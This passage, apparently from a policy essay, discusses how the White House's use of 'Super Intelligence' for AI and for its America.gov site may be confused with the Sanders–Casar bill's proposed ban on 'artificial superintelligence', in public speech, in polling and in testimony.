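The older meaning causes a similar difficulty inside the United States. Trump gave AI a name that was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban "artificial superintelligence" in roughly that older sense. Six days after its sponsors introduced it, the White House launched America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services such as passport renewal, and described the site as powered by super intelligence. A person who heard only the two announcements might think that Congress was considering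 a ban on the website's software.

A court should have no such trouble, because the bill defines its own term and the order doesn't change statutes. The risk is in everyday speech, where the government's "Super Intelligence" and the researchers' "superintelligence" sound the same. In writing, only capital letters and a space distinguish them, and Newsroom America reports that a Federal Trade Commission press release had already used the one-word form. Polls could also become harder to interpret. If fewer people supported a ban on superintelligence in 2027 than in 2025, they might have become less worried about it or started to think the word meant chatbots.

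An official who has to testify about the bill can avoid the problem by describing the systems it covers, such as machines that do better than people at most kinds of mental work. She could also use the bill's full term, "artificial superintelligence", but that includes the word Trump set out to remove.
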